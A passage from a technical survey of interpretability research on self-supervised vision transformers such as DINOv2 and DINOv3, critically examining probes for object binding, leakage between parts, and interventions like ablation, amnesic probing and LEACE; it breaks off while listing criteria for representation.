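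$$s(x,y) = g(x) + g(y), \qquad g(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{b}{2}$$

Let $a$ be a patch on one car and $b$ a patch on another. Then

$$s(a,a) + s(b,b) = 2g(a) + 2g(b) = 2\,s(a,b)$$

The mixed pair's score is therefore the average of the other two scores. If those two are above the threshold for "same", the mixed pair's score must be too.

Pairing a patch with itself is artificial, but the argument also works for four different patches, $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the first car and $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the second:

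$$s(a_1,a_2) + s(b_1,b_2) = s(a_1,b_1) + s(a_2,b_2) = s(a_1,b_2) + s(a_2,b_1)$$

With the threshold at zero, if the probe gets both same-car pairs right, the other two sums are both positive. Each contains at least one positive score, so the probe gets at least two of the four mixed pairs wrong. Replacing $g$ with a deep network would not help, because the argument uses only the addition.

A quadratic probe has no such problem. Suppose every patch on the first car has the token (1, 0) and every patch on the second has (0, 1):

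| Pair | Additive score | Quadratic score, $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the first car | $2w_1 + b$ | 0.5 |
| Both on the second car | $2w_2 + b$ | 0.5 |
| One on each car | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ | −0.5 |

These tokens identify the car as plainly as possible, and an ordinary linear probe on one token could tell the two cars apart. The additive probe still fails on pairs, so its poor score reflects the probe's limits and is weak evidence about how the network stores the information.

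The success of the quadratic probe is even compatible with linear storage. Any symmetric table can be written as $W = \sum_m \lambda_m v_m v_m^\top$, which turns the score into

$$x^\top W y + b = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(v_m\cdot x)(v_m\cdot y) + b$$

Each $v_m \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of one token's numbers, which is what a linear probe computes. The quadratic probe computes several such sums for both tokens and multiplies them to measure whether they agree. It needs the multiplication because "the same object" is a relation between two patches, and the labels "first car" and "second car" don't keep the same meaning from one photograph to the next.

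Comparing the full and diagonal probes is more informative, since the diagonal probe can express the relation in principle. Li and colleagues conclude from the diagonal probe's lower score that the information is spread over many dimensions. That is plausible, but the full probe also has about 500 times as many free weights, which could explain the difference.

### Same object, same class or just nearby

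Two patches of one object usually lie close together, look alike and belong to the same class. A probe could use any of these facts to predict that two patches come from the same object.

Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the probe's predictions increasingly matched individual objects up to the middle layers, but in later layers they grouped all the red cars as one object. The predictions got worse at separating the identical cars at about the depth where a linear probe for each patch's position became less accurate. The position probe's error rose markedly at layer 21.

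The network can tell identical cars apart only by their position. If two patches have the same pixels and the same position embedding, they produce the same queries, keys and values, so attention gives them the same output. The researchers took four copies of one car and subtracted each patch's token in the first copy from the token of the matching patch in each of the others. The differences formed a separate cluster for each copy, which the researchers interpret as a low-dimensional code for object identity. But a code for position would give the same clusters, because all the patches in a copy are displaced from their matches in the first copy by the same amount.

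Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reused the quadratic probe to examine the role of distance. He trained it on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs and then looked only at pairs from the same object. On large objects in DINOv3-Large, the average predicted probability of "same" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 steps apart. An exponential curve with a floor fitted the results well:

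$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On photographs from COCO, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The curves for small and large objects nearly coincided, so the probe's trouble with large objects seems to come from their more distant pairs.

Singal found the decline with three types of probe and concludes that it comes from the representation. But all three were trained on the same kind of pairs, in which patches that are far apart are less likely to belong to the same object. Any probe that can recover position from the tokens should therefore learn to predict "different" more often for distant patches. Training on pairs matched for distance would remove this correlation.

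His results on object classes are easier to interpret. When two patches came from different objects, the probe recognised them as different less often if the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it stayed at about 13 points after he matched the pairs for distance or object size. A threshold on plain similarity gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points. The probe's same-object predictions therefore depend partly on object class.

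The most relevant test for the study of parts used ADE20K's part labels. Singal paired a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with a patch on the rest of the mug. The probe grouped such pairs as often as it grouped two patches from the whole. This shows that a handle's token shares something with the tokens of the whole mug that a probe can pick out. It doesn't show that the tokens lack information about part boundaries, because the probe was trained to ignore those boundaries.

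The similarity and closeness of patches don't fully explain the probes' results. *I Walk the Line* (2026) describes probes trained on images of two random blobs with identical shape, colour and texture. The probes generally did worse on control images that kept each patch's content and position but broke up the continuous outline. Because a continuous outline can extend over many patches, the network must have combined information across them. The probes' performance improved from the early to the middle layers.

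### Shuffling the same-object vectors

To test whether this information affects the network's performance, Li and colleagues altered the tokens of DINOv2-Large at layer 18, where the probe did best. They treated $b(x) = Wx$ as the part of a token that encodes which object it belongs to, and shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image. They then trained new linear heads for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each patch, and instance segmentation, which also separates objects of the same class. They also measured the DINO loss, using the pretrained network as both student and teacher.

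| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

All three measures get steadily worse. The loss rises by about 9%, the semantic score falls by 11%, and the instance score falls by 20%. One would expect this larger drop in the instance score if the shuffled vectors help to separate objects.

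The experiment has no matched control, so the five-point fall can't be attributed to shuffling the same-object information. Moving any sizeable component of a token to the wrong patch is likely to lower performance, whatever the component encodes. A control would shuffle a random set of directions with the same number of dimensions and the same share of the tokens' variance. Only a fall larger than the control's would point to the same-object information.

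How much of the token's information $Wx$ keeps depends on the rank of $W$. One version of the probe limits this rank, while another only penalises large weights. If $W$ has full rank, $Wx$ contains everything that was in the token, including its class and position. Semantic segmentation never requires telling two cars apart, so the drop in performance on that task suggests that the shuffled vectors carried some class information.

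The researchers also tried the opposite change, moving each patch's vector towards the average for its object, which they calculated from the true outlines. Replacing each vector with that average raised the instance score from 35.14 to 37.02 but lowered the semantic score to 43.59. The higher instance score is unsurprising because the true outlines supply part of the answer.

The abstract states that the signal "actively guides attention". The evidence is a correlation between the probe's scores at one layer and the attention weights at the next, which was 0.163 in one middle layer and 0.201 in another. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance, and patches that look alike could have both high scores and high attention without either causing the other.

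Li and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that they do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on downstream tasks, and that splitting each token cleanly into "features" and "binding" is a simplifying assumption. Their measure of the DINO loss also leaves out the iBOT loss, the part of DINOv2's training that acts directly on patch tokens.

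### Predicting one part's attributes from another

A token can encode which bird it belongs to without encoding what the rest of the bird looks like. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage between parts, where one part's token also encodes what other parts look like. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it.

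The researchers used bird images from CUB, with 248 attributes assigned to seven body parts, and face images from CelebA, with 32 attributes assigned to eight parts. For example, "hooked bill" belongs to the head and "wearing lipstick" to the mouth. They got the part masks from PDiscoFormer, a part-discovery method described earlier. For each discovered part, they computed one vector from a frozen network and trained a linear layer to predict all the attributes from it, including those of other parts.

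The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if every image with an attribute ranks above every image without it, averaged over attributes. Let $\text{mAP}^k_g$ be the score for the attributes of part $g$ when the probe reads the vector of discovered part $k$. Let $K_g^+$ be the discovered parts that match $g$, and $K_g^-$ the rest. Part specificity is the average advantage of the right parts over the wrong ones:

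$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \text{mAP}^k_g \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \text{mAP}^k_g$$

The final score averages $\text{PS}_g$ over all parts. Here is an example with two parts and invented numbers:

| Attributes to predict | From the head's vector | From the wing's vector | $\text{PS}_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head attributes | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Wing attributes | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

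The part specificity in this example is 0.02, which means a probe can predict the bill's shape from the wing's vector almost as well as from the bill's own vector.

A score may be low because information about the bill reached the wing's tokens through attention, or because the wing's own pixels are enough to guess the bill, since a bird with black wings often has a black bill. To separate these causes, Aniraj and colleagues compared two ways of computing a part's vector.

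### Late and early masking

With late masking, the network processes the whole image as usual, and the researchers then average the final patch tokens inside the part's mask. By this point, every token has had access to the whole bird.

With early masking, they separate the parts before the first layer. Each part gets its own copy of the class token and of any registers, and a mask $M$ blocks attention between parts at every layer:

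$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to the same part} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding $-\infty$ to an attention score before the softmax makes the attention weight exactly zero. The part's vector is its own class token after the last layer, which has received information only from patches inside the mask. The probe can still use correlations between wing colour and bill colour, but no information from outside the mask reaches the vector through attention.

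| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Under late masking, the right part has an advantage of only a few hundredths in all of these networks, and early masking increases this advantage in every case. The paper summarises the increase as roughly threefold on birds and tenfold on faces. In its table, only DINOv3 reaches a factor of three on birds, and the other networks range from 1.2 to 2.5. On faces, the factors range from about 4 to 15.

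Results for birds and faces are similar under late masking but very different under early masking. Aniraj and colleagues explain this by noting that the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to go together, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling. On birds, much of the wrong part's success remains when the parts are isolated and probably comes from correlation, so the evidence for leakage comes mainly from the faces.

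Networks designed to have more local features showed the same pattern. SelfPatch, whose training includes a task for patches, scored 0.047 on birds and 0.056 on faces with late masking. SAM had the highest late score on faces, 0.094, but only 0.017 on birds. Neither has a token that gathers information from the whole image, so the researchers could not compute an early score the same way.

MAE has the smallest gap on birds, from 0.033 to 0.040. A small gap can come from little leakage between tokens or from a weak early score. MAE's late score on faces is the highest in the table, which is consistent with less leakage, but its early scores are the lowest on both datasets. MAE's loss applies to predicted pixels and gives the class token no target of its own, so that token may describe an isolated part poorly.

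### Chest X-rays

Part specificity can only be measured for attributes that always belong to the same part, but a disease can appear in different places. For chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues therefore picked the discovered part whose vector most strongly predicted a finding, and checked whether that part overlapped the region radiologists had outlined. The score is the share of X-rays with the finding in which the two regions overlap at all.

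With late masking, the strongest evidence for a finding came from a part that touched the diseased region in 53% of cases for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and 49% for DINOv3, averaged over ten findings. Early masking raised these figures to 62% and 57%. A device such as a chest drain could explain the cases where the strongest evidence came from elsewhere, because doctors insert drains to treat some of the same conditions.

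The improvement is uneven. RAD-DINO's score for a collapsed lung rose from 0.40 to 0.90, while its score for lung lesions fell from 0.43 to 0.36. All the scores for a collapsed lung are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they come from about ten X-rays. Without the collapsed lung scores, RAD-DINO's average rises only from 0.54 to 0.59.

The paper also reports a larger gain, from 0.58 to 0.76, for a model that learns its part masks and adds a second network with isolated parts. This gain is harder to interpret because the second network makes the masks expand, and a larger mask is more likely to touch the outlined region by chance. The comparison between early and late masking on a frozen network doesn't have this problem because the masks stay the same.

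The researchers interpret the expansion as a sign of leakage. If tokens on the left lung also describe the right one, a method can predict a disease of either lung from a mask that covers only the left, and the researchers observed such masks. Isolation removes this shortcut, so the mask has to cover all the relevant tissue. On birds, regions from a second network with strictly separated parts had an ARI of 71.0% against labelled points, compared with 42.0% when soft masks still let some information through.

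### Other explanations for the gap

Correlation between attributes should affect both kinds of masking, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but it does affect what kind of leakage the gap shows. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes a widely used version of the bird labels in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same attributes. With such labels, a probe that identifies the species from the wing can predict the bill's colour without any information from the bill. Aniraj and colleagues list a larger set of attributes, but species still determines many of them. With late masking, the wing's vector may therefore contain the species, which attention gathered from the whole bird, but nothing specific about the bill.

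Such shortcuts do not seem to be the only cause of leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that models that predict attributes can rely on features outside the relevant region even in datasets where those features offer no advantage.

A more serious objection is that early masking gives the network unfamiliar input, since DINOv3 was not trained on isolated mouths. If it represents them poorly, its vectors may still encode obvious local features, such as lipstick, but lose the subtler cues a probe would need to predict other parts. Part specificity would then rise even if the unmasked vectors contained no leaked information.

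*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measures how isolation affects bird classifiers that base their decision on parts. When each part was encoded separately, PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Retraining its last layers and classifier on isolated parts raised accuracy to 85.1%. Most of the initial loss can't have come from missing evidence, since the isolated parts still contained enough to identify nearly as many birds. The exact share is uncertain because retraining may help for other reasons. On aircraft, the retrained version scored 84.7% and the original 50.6%.

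Their result for a frozen network is closer to the question. They kept the giant version of DINOv2 fixed and trained only a classifier on the averaged tokens of each part. Isolating the parts lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.2%, so a frozen DINOv2's tokens for isolated bird parts evidently contain enough information to identify the species. The researchers made the input easier by cropping each photograph to the bird and shifting each part's position embeddings to the centre of the grid.

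MAE offers another check because its encoder learned from images with three-quarters of their patches missing. Isolated parts should therefore differ less from its training input, although those patches were removed at random. Its part specificity on faces still rises from 0.061 to 0.241 when parts are isolated. Aniraj and colleagues also trained a second DINOv3 on isolated face parts so that it could adapt to them. Its part specificity was 0.167, compared with 0.017 for the version without isolation. The frozen network with early masking scored higher, at 0.266. Unfamiliar input may have inflated that score, although the masks also differed.

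The two conditions also use different tokens, since late masking averages patch tokens and early masking uses a class token. The BEiT results showed that a probe can score very differently on the two with the same image and network. A cleaner design would average the patch tokens in both conditions and change only the attention.

Tomczyk and colleagues did this in their frozen experiment. They also measured how much the evidence from each part changes when mean colour replaces all the other parts. If $e_n(x)$ is the evidence from part $n$ in the full image and $e_n(x_n)$ is the evidence when only that part remains, the measure is

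$$\text{cross} = \frac{\sum_n \lvert e_n(x_n) - e_n(x) \rvert}{\sum_n \lvert e_n(x) \rvert}$$

The leakage measure was 8.2% with ordinary attention and is zero by design with isolated parts, so there is leakage when the pooling stays the same. The amount also depends on training. The measure rose to 20.4% after the researchers fine-tuned the last four layers to classify birds with full attention, and it was 42.8% for PDiscoFormer. Training a network to name species seems to increase how much it mixes the parts, so results from such classifiers probably overstate the mixing in a frozen self-supervised network.

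The 8.2% change and the part specificities close to zero can both be right, even though the change seems small given such low specificities. The change concerns the total evidence for a species, most of which may well come from the part itself. A linear probe can give a large weight to a weak direction, so information about the bill could take up very little of the wing's vector and still be easy to read.

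These experiments make it likely that a part's vector in a frozen network contains information about other parts. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the gap between late and early masking also includes the change of tokens and some effect of unfamiliar input. Early masking may not block all information about other parts either. PDiscoFormer computes its masks from the whole image, so a mask's shape can reveal something about neighbouring parts. A patch on the boundary between two parts can also contain pixels from both.

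### What counts as a beak feature

"Beak feature" can mean a direction that is active on beak patches or one that encodes what the beak looks like. Leakage affects claims about these two kinds of direction differently.

For the first claim, suppose the token of patch $i$ is $h_i = o + u_i$, where $o$ is information that all the patches of one bird share, such as its species, and $u_i$ is specific to the patch. For any probe with weights $w$, the difference in score between two patches of that bird is

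$$w\cdot h_i - w\cdot h_j = w\cdot(u_i - u_j)$$

The shared information can raise the "beak" score of every patch on a bird, but it cancels when those patches are compared, so it can't help the probe separate the beak from the wing. A probe that outlines the beak correctly within each bird must use something that differs between the patches. The simplest form of the leakage objection therefore doesn't apply to part segmentation results. The evidence may still come from outside the beak's own pixels, because $u_i$ may encode "next to the eye, at the front of the head".

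The second claim has weaker support. A linear probe may predict "black bill" very well from beak tokens, but it may also do so when trained on wing tokens. In DINOv3, probes for bird attributes scored on average 0.019 higher on the part the attribute describes than on other parts. The direction the probe finds could represent a black bill, black plumage or crows, and a high score on beak tokens does not show which.

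The same applies to the dictionary features described earlier. If a feature is active only on rabbits' ears, its location is a good reason to name it "ear". If its activation is higher on some ears than on others, the difference may depend on the ears themselves or on the breed of rabbit.

Subtracting the object's average token from each of its patches would remove $o$, but also facts that really are true of every part, such as the colour of an all-black bird. It would leave any leakage that varies from patch to patch.

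A more direct test is to give a bird in an image a different beak, leave the other pixels alone, and see which tokens change. A feature that describes the beak should change with the new beak but not with an edit to the wing. Tomczyk and colleagues made such swaps in their own classifier, which isolates the parts. On datasets of closely related classes, the swapped part indicated the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The evidence from the other parts hardly changed, but their design all but guarantees that. In an ordinary DINOv2, where attention connects the parts, the same swap would show how much the beak's appearance affects the tokens for the rest of the bird.

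## Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Swapping a bird's beak and observing how the bird's tokens change would show where the network stores information about the beak, but not that anything later in the network depends on it.

### A feature the output ignores

Suppose a small network keeps two numbers for each patch, $h_1$ for "wheel" and $h_2$ for "car", and computes its output as $y = 2h_2 - 1$.

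| Patch | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output | Output with $h_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of a car | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Door of a car | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel of a bicycle | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Road | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe with weights (1, 0) detects every wheel. But $h_1$ does not appear in the formula for the output, so erasing it does not change what the network outputs.

Vision transformers can easily carry features they don't use, because each layer adds to the token and an early feature can persist even if no later layer uses it. For example, DeiT, DINO and MoCo v3 take their outputs from the class token alone, so whatever a probe finds in the patch tokens after the last layer cannot affect the label or the loss. The part segmentation scores that Zhu and colleagues report for DINO come from these patch tokens. The scores therefore measure information that DINO's training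 task can't use at that point, although earlier layers may have used it. In iBOT and DINOv2, the loss on masked patches does depend on the final patch tokens.

### Changing the feature inside the network

The standard test for use is an intervention:

1. Run an image through the network up to some layer and change the feature in its tokens.
2. Run the remaining layers on the changed tokens.
3. Measure the network's own output or loss.
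4. Repeat with a random change of the same size.

If $c$ stands for the remaining layers, $a$ for the change and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the effect is

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(c(a(h)))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(c(h))\bigr]$$

The more $\Delta$ exceeds its value for random changes, the stronger the evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. The same-object ablation by Li and colleagues included the first three steps but not the fourth.

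A random change can be much smaller than the probe's change even when both remove the same number of directions. Removing one random direction from a token of 768 numbers removes on average 1/768 of its squared length, or 0.13%, while a direction chosen by a probe may account for much more. The effect also depends on what replaces the removed component. Setting it to zero can give the later layers tokens unlike any they normally receive, while replacing it with its average is less disruptive. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that setting the registers of DINO networks to zero exaggerates how much the network depends on their content.

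*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows the method on a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. The network answers 2 for an image with two objects and 1 when one of them is removed. Copying the missing object's tokens from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, the researchers copied in the other direction, using the tokens of the object that appears in both images. This changed the answer from 2 to 1, so in those layers that object's tokens evidently affected the count for the whole image. These results are evidence that the network uses the information in the tokens, because the researchers measured the network's own answer.

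### Removing the direction a depth probe reads

In *From Edges to Depth*, Jainum Sanghavi combined layer-by-layer probing with two interventions. The network was a Base-size vision transformer trained with labels, so the study is relevant here only for its method.

One set of probes predicted whether a patch overlaps a boundary that most annotators had drawn. Ranking patches at random would give an average precision of about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test photographs. The linear probe reached an average precision of 0.833 at layer 5, compared with about 0.60 on an untrained copy of the network. At layer 12 it scored 0.617, hardly better than the untrained copy's 0.593.

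The paper's central finding is that depth becomes readable two to three layers after boundaries. This delay is doubtful because the linear depth probe, which did best at layer 8, had the same error at layer 5 to the precision given. MLP probes showed no delay, since they read boundaries best at layers 6 and 7 and depth best at layer 6.

To test whether the depth direction matters, Sanghavi took the depth probe's weights $w$, scaled them to length one ($\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$), and removed that direction from every token:

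$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

This raised the depth error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. According to the paper, removing random directions changed the error by less than 1%, but its table shows average increases of 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6. The paper concludes that depth is concentrated in a single direction.

### Why the error had to rise

Consider what the same probe computes after the removal. Since $w\cdot\hat w = \lVert w\rVert$,

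$$w\cdot h' + b = w\cdot h - (h\cdot\hat w)\lVert w\rVert + b = w\cdot h - w\cdot h + b = b$$

The probe now predicts the same depth $b$ for every patch in every photograph, so its error must rise. This calculation doesn't involve the later layers, so the result would be the same even if they didn't use depth at all.

The size of the increase is not informative either. A well-fitted probe's average prediction equals the average depth $\bar z$, so $b = \bar z - w\cdot\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average token. If $w\cdot\bar h$ is large, $b$ is far from any typical depth and the error is very large. The paper interprets the smaller increase at layer 6 as a sign that depth is spread over several directions there, but the increase may be smaller only because $b$ happened to be closer to a typical depth.

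Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually, by a fraction $\alpha$. The probe then predicts $(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot h + b$. For a probe fitted by least squares, the squared error on the training photographs is

$$\text{error}(\alpha) = \text{error}(0) + \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot h)^2\bigr]$$

which rises smoothly for any such probe. The absolute error, which the paper reports, is a convex function of $\alpha$ and can't jump about either.

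Refitting the probe after the removal would have avoided this problem, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. The size of the error also suggests that the probe wasn't refitted. A refitted probe could always predict the average depth, yet the error at layer 0 reached 2.85 metres, compared with about 1.2 metres for a probe on the untrained copy.

The paper gives two replies to the charge of circularity. The first is that if the probe had found an arbitrary direction, gradual removal would have produced an erratic curve, but the formula above shows that it would not. The second is that the random directions rule out circularity. But removing a random unit vector $\hat r$ changes the prediction by $(h\cdot\hat r)(w\cdot\hat r)$, which is usually small because a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with $w$. The small effect of random directions is therefore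 almost as predictable as the large effect of the probe's own direction. In its list of limitations, the paper concedes that the direction matters for the probe but not necessarily for the network's classifications, and that showing an effect on classifications would require measuring the network's class scores.

The second intervention, activation patching, does run the later layers. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced one image's component along $\hat w$ with the other's and measured how far the outputs of the depth probes at later layers moved towards the second image's depth. A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. A change at layer 1 kept 12% at layer 2. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer.

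The decay could also occur even if the network recomputed nothing. If the later layers pass the change $\delta\,\hat w_L$ along untouched, the probe's reading at layer $T$ changes by $\delta\,(w_T\cdot\hat w_L)$, which is small if the probes at the two layers have different directions. Reporting the angles between the probes would help separate the two explanations, as would patching random directions. The experiment also measures all its results with depth probes. A vision transformer of this type classifies from its class token, so a changed depth reading in the patch tokens at layer 12 shows that information survived, but not that the classification depended on it.

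### Erasing a property from a language model

Removing a probe's direction can make that probe fail even though the property is still partly readable. Suppose $h_1$ is depth plus lighting and $h_2$ is lighting alone, with depth and lighting independent and equally variable. The probe $w = (1, -1)$ reads depth perfectly. Removing its direction leaves $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal to lighting plus half the depth. The old probe now gives the same answer for every patch, but a refitted probe can still explain 20% of the variance in depth.

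In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal, fitting a new linear probe and removing its directions each time, until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors from the language model BERT to its word-prediction layer and measured how accurately it predicted words. Its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

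| Property removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction | Word prediction, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
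| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily read information about phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did much more damage than the random control, which is good evidence that the network uses it. The 87-point fall after removing grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was only 0.09, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

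In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated the tests with that word hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy to about half a point below the random control for phrase starts and one point below it for phrase ends. Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries may therefore depend on the task. It may also depend on the layer, since Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT could have finished using the boundaries before the point where they intervened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that performance can stay the same after information is removed because the network has a redundant copy of it or another route to the same output.

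### Erasing less with LEACE

Removing hundreds of directions damages much more than the property of interest. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions did more damage than the repeated method in two of three cases. It did not do more damage than the more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. If wheel patches and other patches have the same average token, any weighted sum also has the same average for both. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that brings this about. For one yes-or-no property, or for depth read with squared error, the formula reduces to

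$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot s}\, s$$

Here $w$ contains the weights of the least-squares probe, and $s$ contains the covariance of each number in the token with the property. The probe determines how much to remove, but $s$, not $w$, sets the direction of the removal. In the example with lighting, $s$ is (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts the depth from $h_1$ and leaves the lighting in both numbers. A refitted linear probe then cannot recover the depth.

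To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the repeated method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. The choice of method also changed which layer seemed to matter most, because erasing parts of speech damaged word prediction most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the repeated method.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

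A network may still use a property even if erasing it with LEACE has no effect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover what LEACE has hidden from linear ones. In the earlier example with wheels at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other patches at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes average zero, so LEACE would change nothing and a later layer could still pick out the wheels.

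An effect doesn't prove use either, because LEACE must also remove anything linearly correlated with the label. Suppose that 10% of patches in the small network at the start of this section show wheels, and that 80% of wheel patches and 30% of other patches belong to cars. To make wheels unreadable, LEACE has to lower the "car" number of wheel patches. The output for a car's wheel then falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the network never uses $h_1$.

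Elazar and colleagues control for correlated properties by giving the correct labels back and retraining the later layers. That control would not reveal the mistake here, because the altered "car" number and the wheel label together determine the original number exactly. A better safeguard is to use photographs in which wheel patches belong to cars as often as other patches do, or to erase "wheel" separately within each kind of object. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies a similar restriction within each class of the main task.

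### Interventions on self-supervised vision networks

Recent work on self-supervised networks mostly changes features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests SAE features in a toy model whose true features are known, offers a useful measure for such experiments, the drop in the target feature's output divided by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the intervention can't be distinguished from general damage.

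Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed features of DINOv3 and turned the results into images. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its direction, the altered token is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and setting $\gamma = 2$ doubles its strength. Adding only the difference keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the result. The altered tokens pass through DINOv3's last layer, and a separately trained decoder converts them into a picture. In one case, the images that most activated a feature suggested that it stood for pale tail feathers, but it could also have stood for the tail's pose or for flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which left little reason to prefer the other interpretations.

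The altered pictures were scored as explanations by how well they helped a language model that accepts images predict which of two photographs activates a feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, accuracy was 73.0% when the model saw examples of high and low activation, and 74.8% when it also saw the altered pictures. On ImageNet, adding the pictures lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. The gain on bird photographs is small, and the comparison doesn't include pictures made by changing random directions.

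Gu and colleagues also checked whether the targeted feature changed in the intended direction. It did in 64.4% of cases for patch features, where chance would give about 50%, and in 87.0% of cases for class-token features. They changed each class-token feature indirectly, by altering the patch features that feature was most sensitive to, so some response was expected. The result still suggests that DINOv3's last layer computes its class token partly from those patch features. But the measurement is indirect, because they decoded the tokens into an image and then encoded that image again.

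*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the effect of changing a network's representations by how a language model attached to the network describes the image. When the researchers removed a "chocolate" direction from the DINOv2 patches showing a cookie, the description changed from a girl eating a chocolate cookie to a girl eating a sandwich. Changes to I-JEPA, another self-supervised network, worked less consistently. With CLIP, changing selected patches often had no effect, and changing all of them produced descriptions of things not in the image.

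Both studies show that a model connected to the network, either a decoder or a language model, responds to the feature. These models are not part of DINOv3 or DINOv2, and in this respect they resemble large nonlinear probes. Their use of the feature may be what matters to people who build on frozen networks, but it is weak evidence about whether the feature helps the network with its own training task. The DINO loss in the same-object ablation comes closer to measuring that.

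### What it takes to call a feature a concept

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

- **Information:** the activity contains information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity can be wrong about the property.

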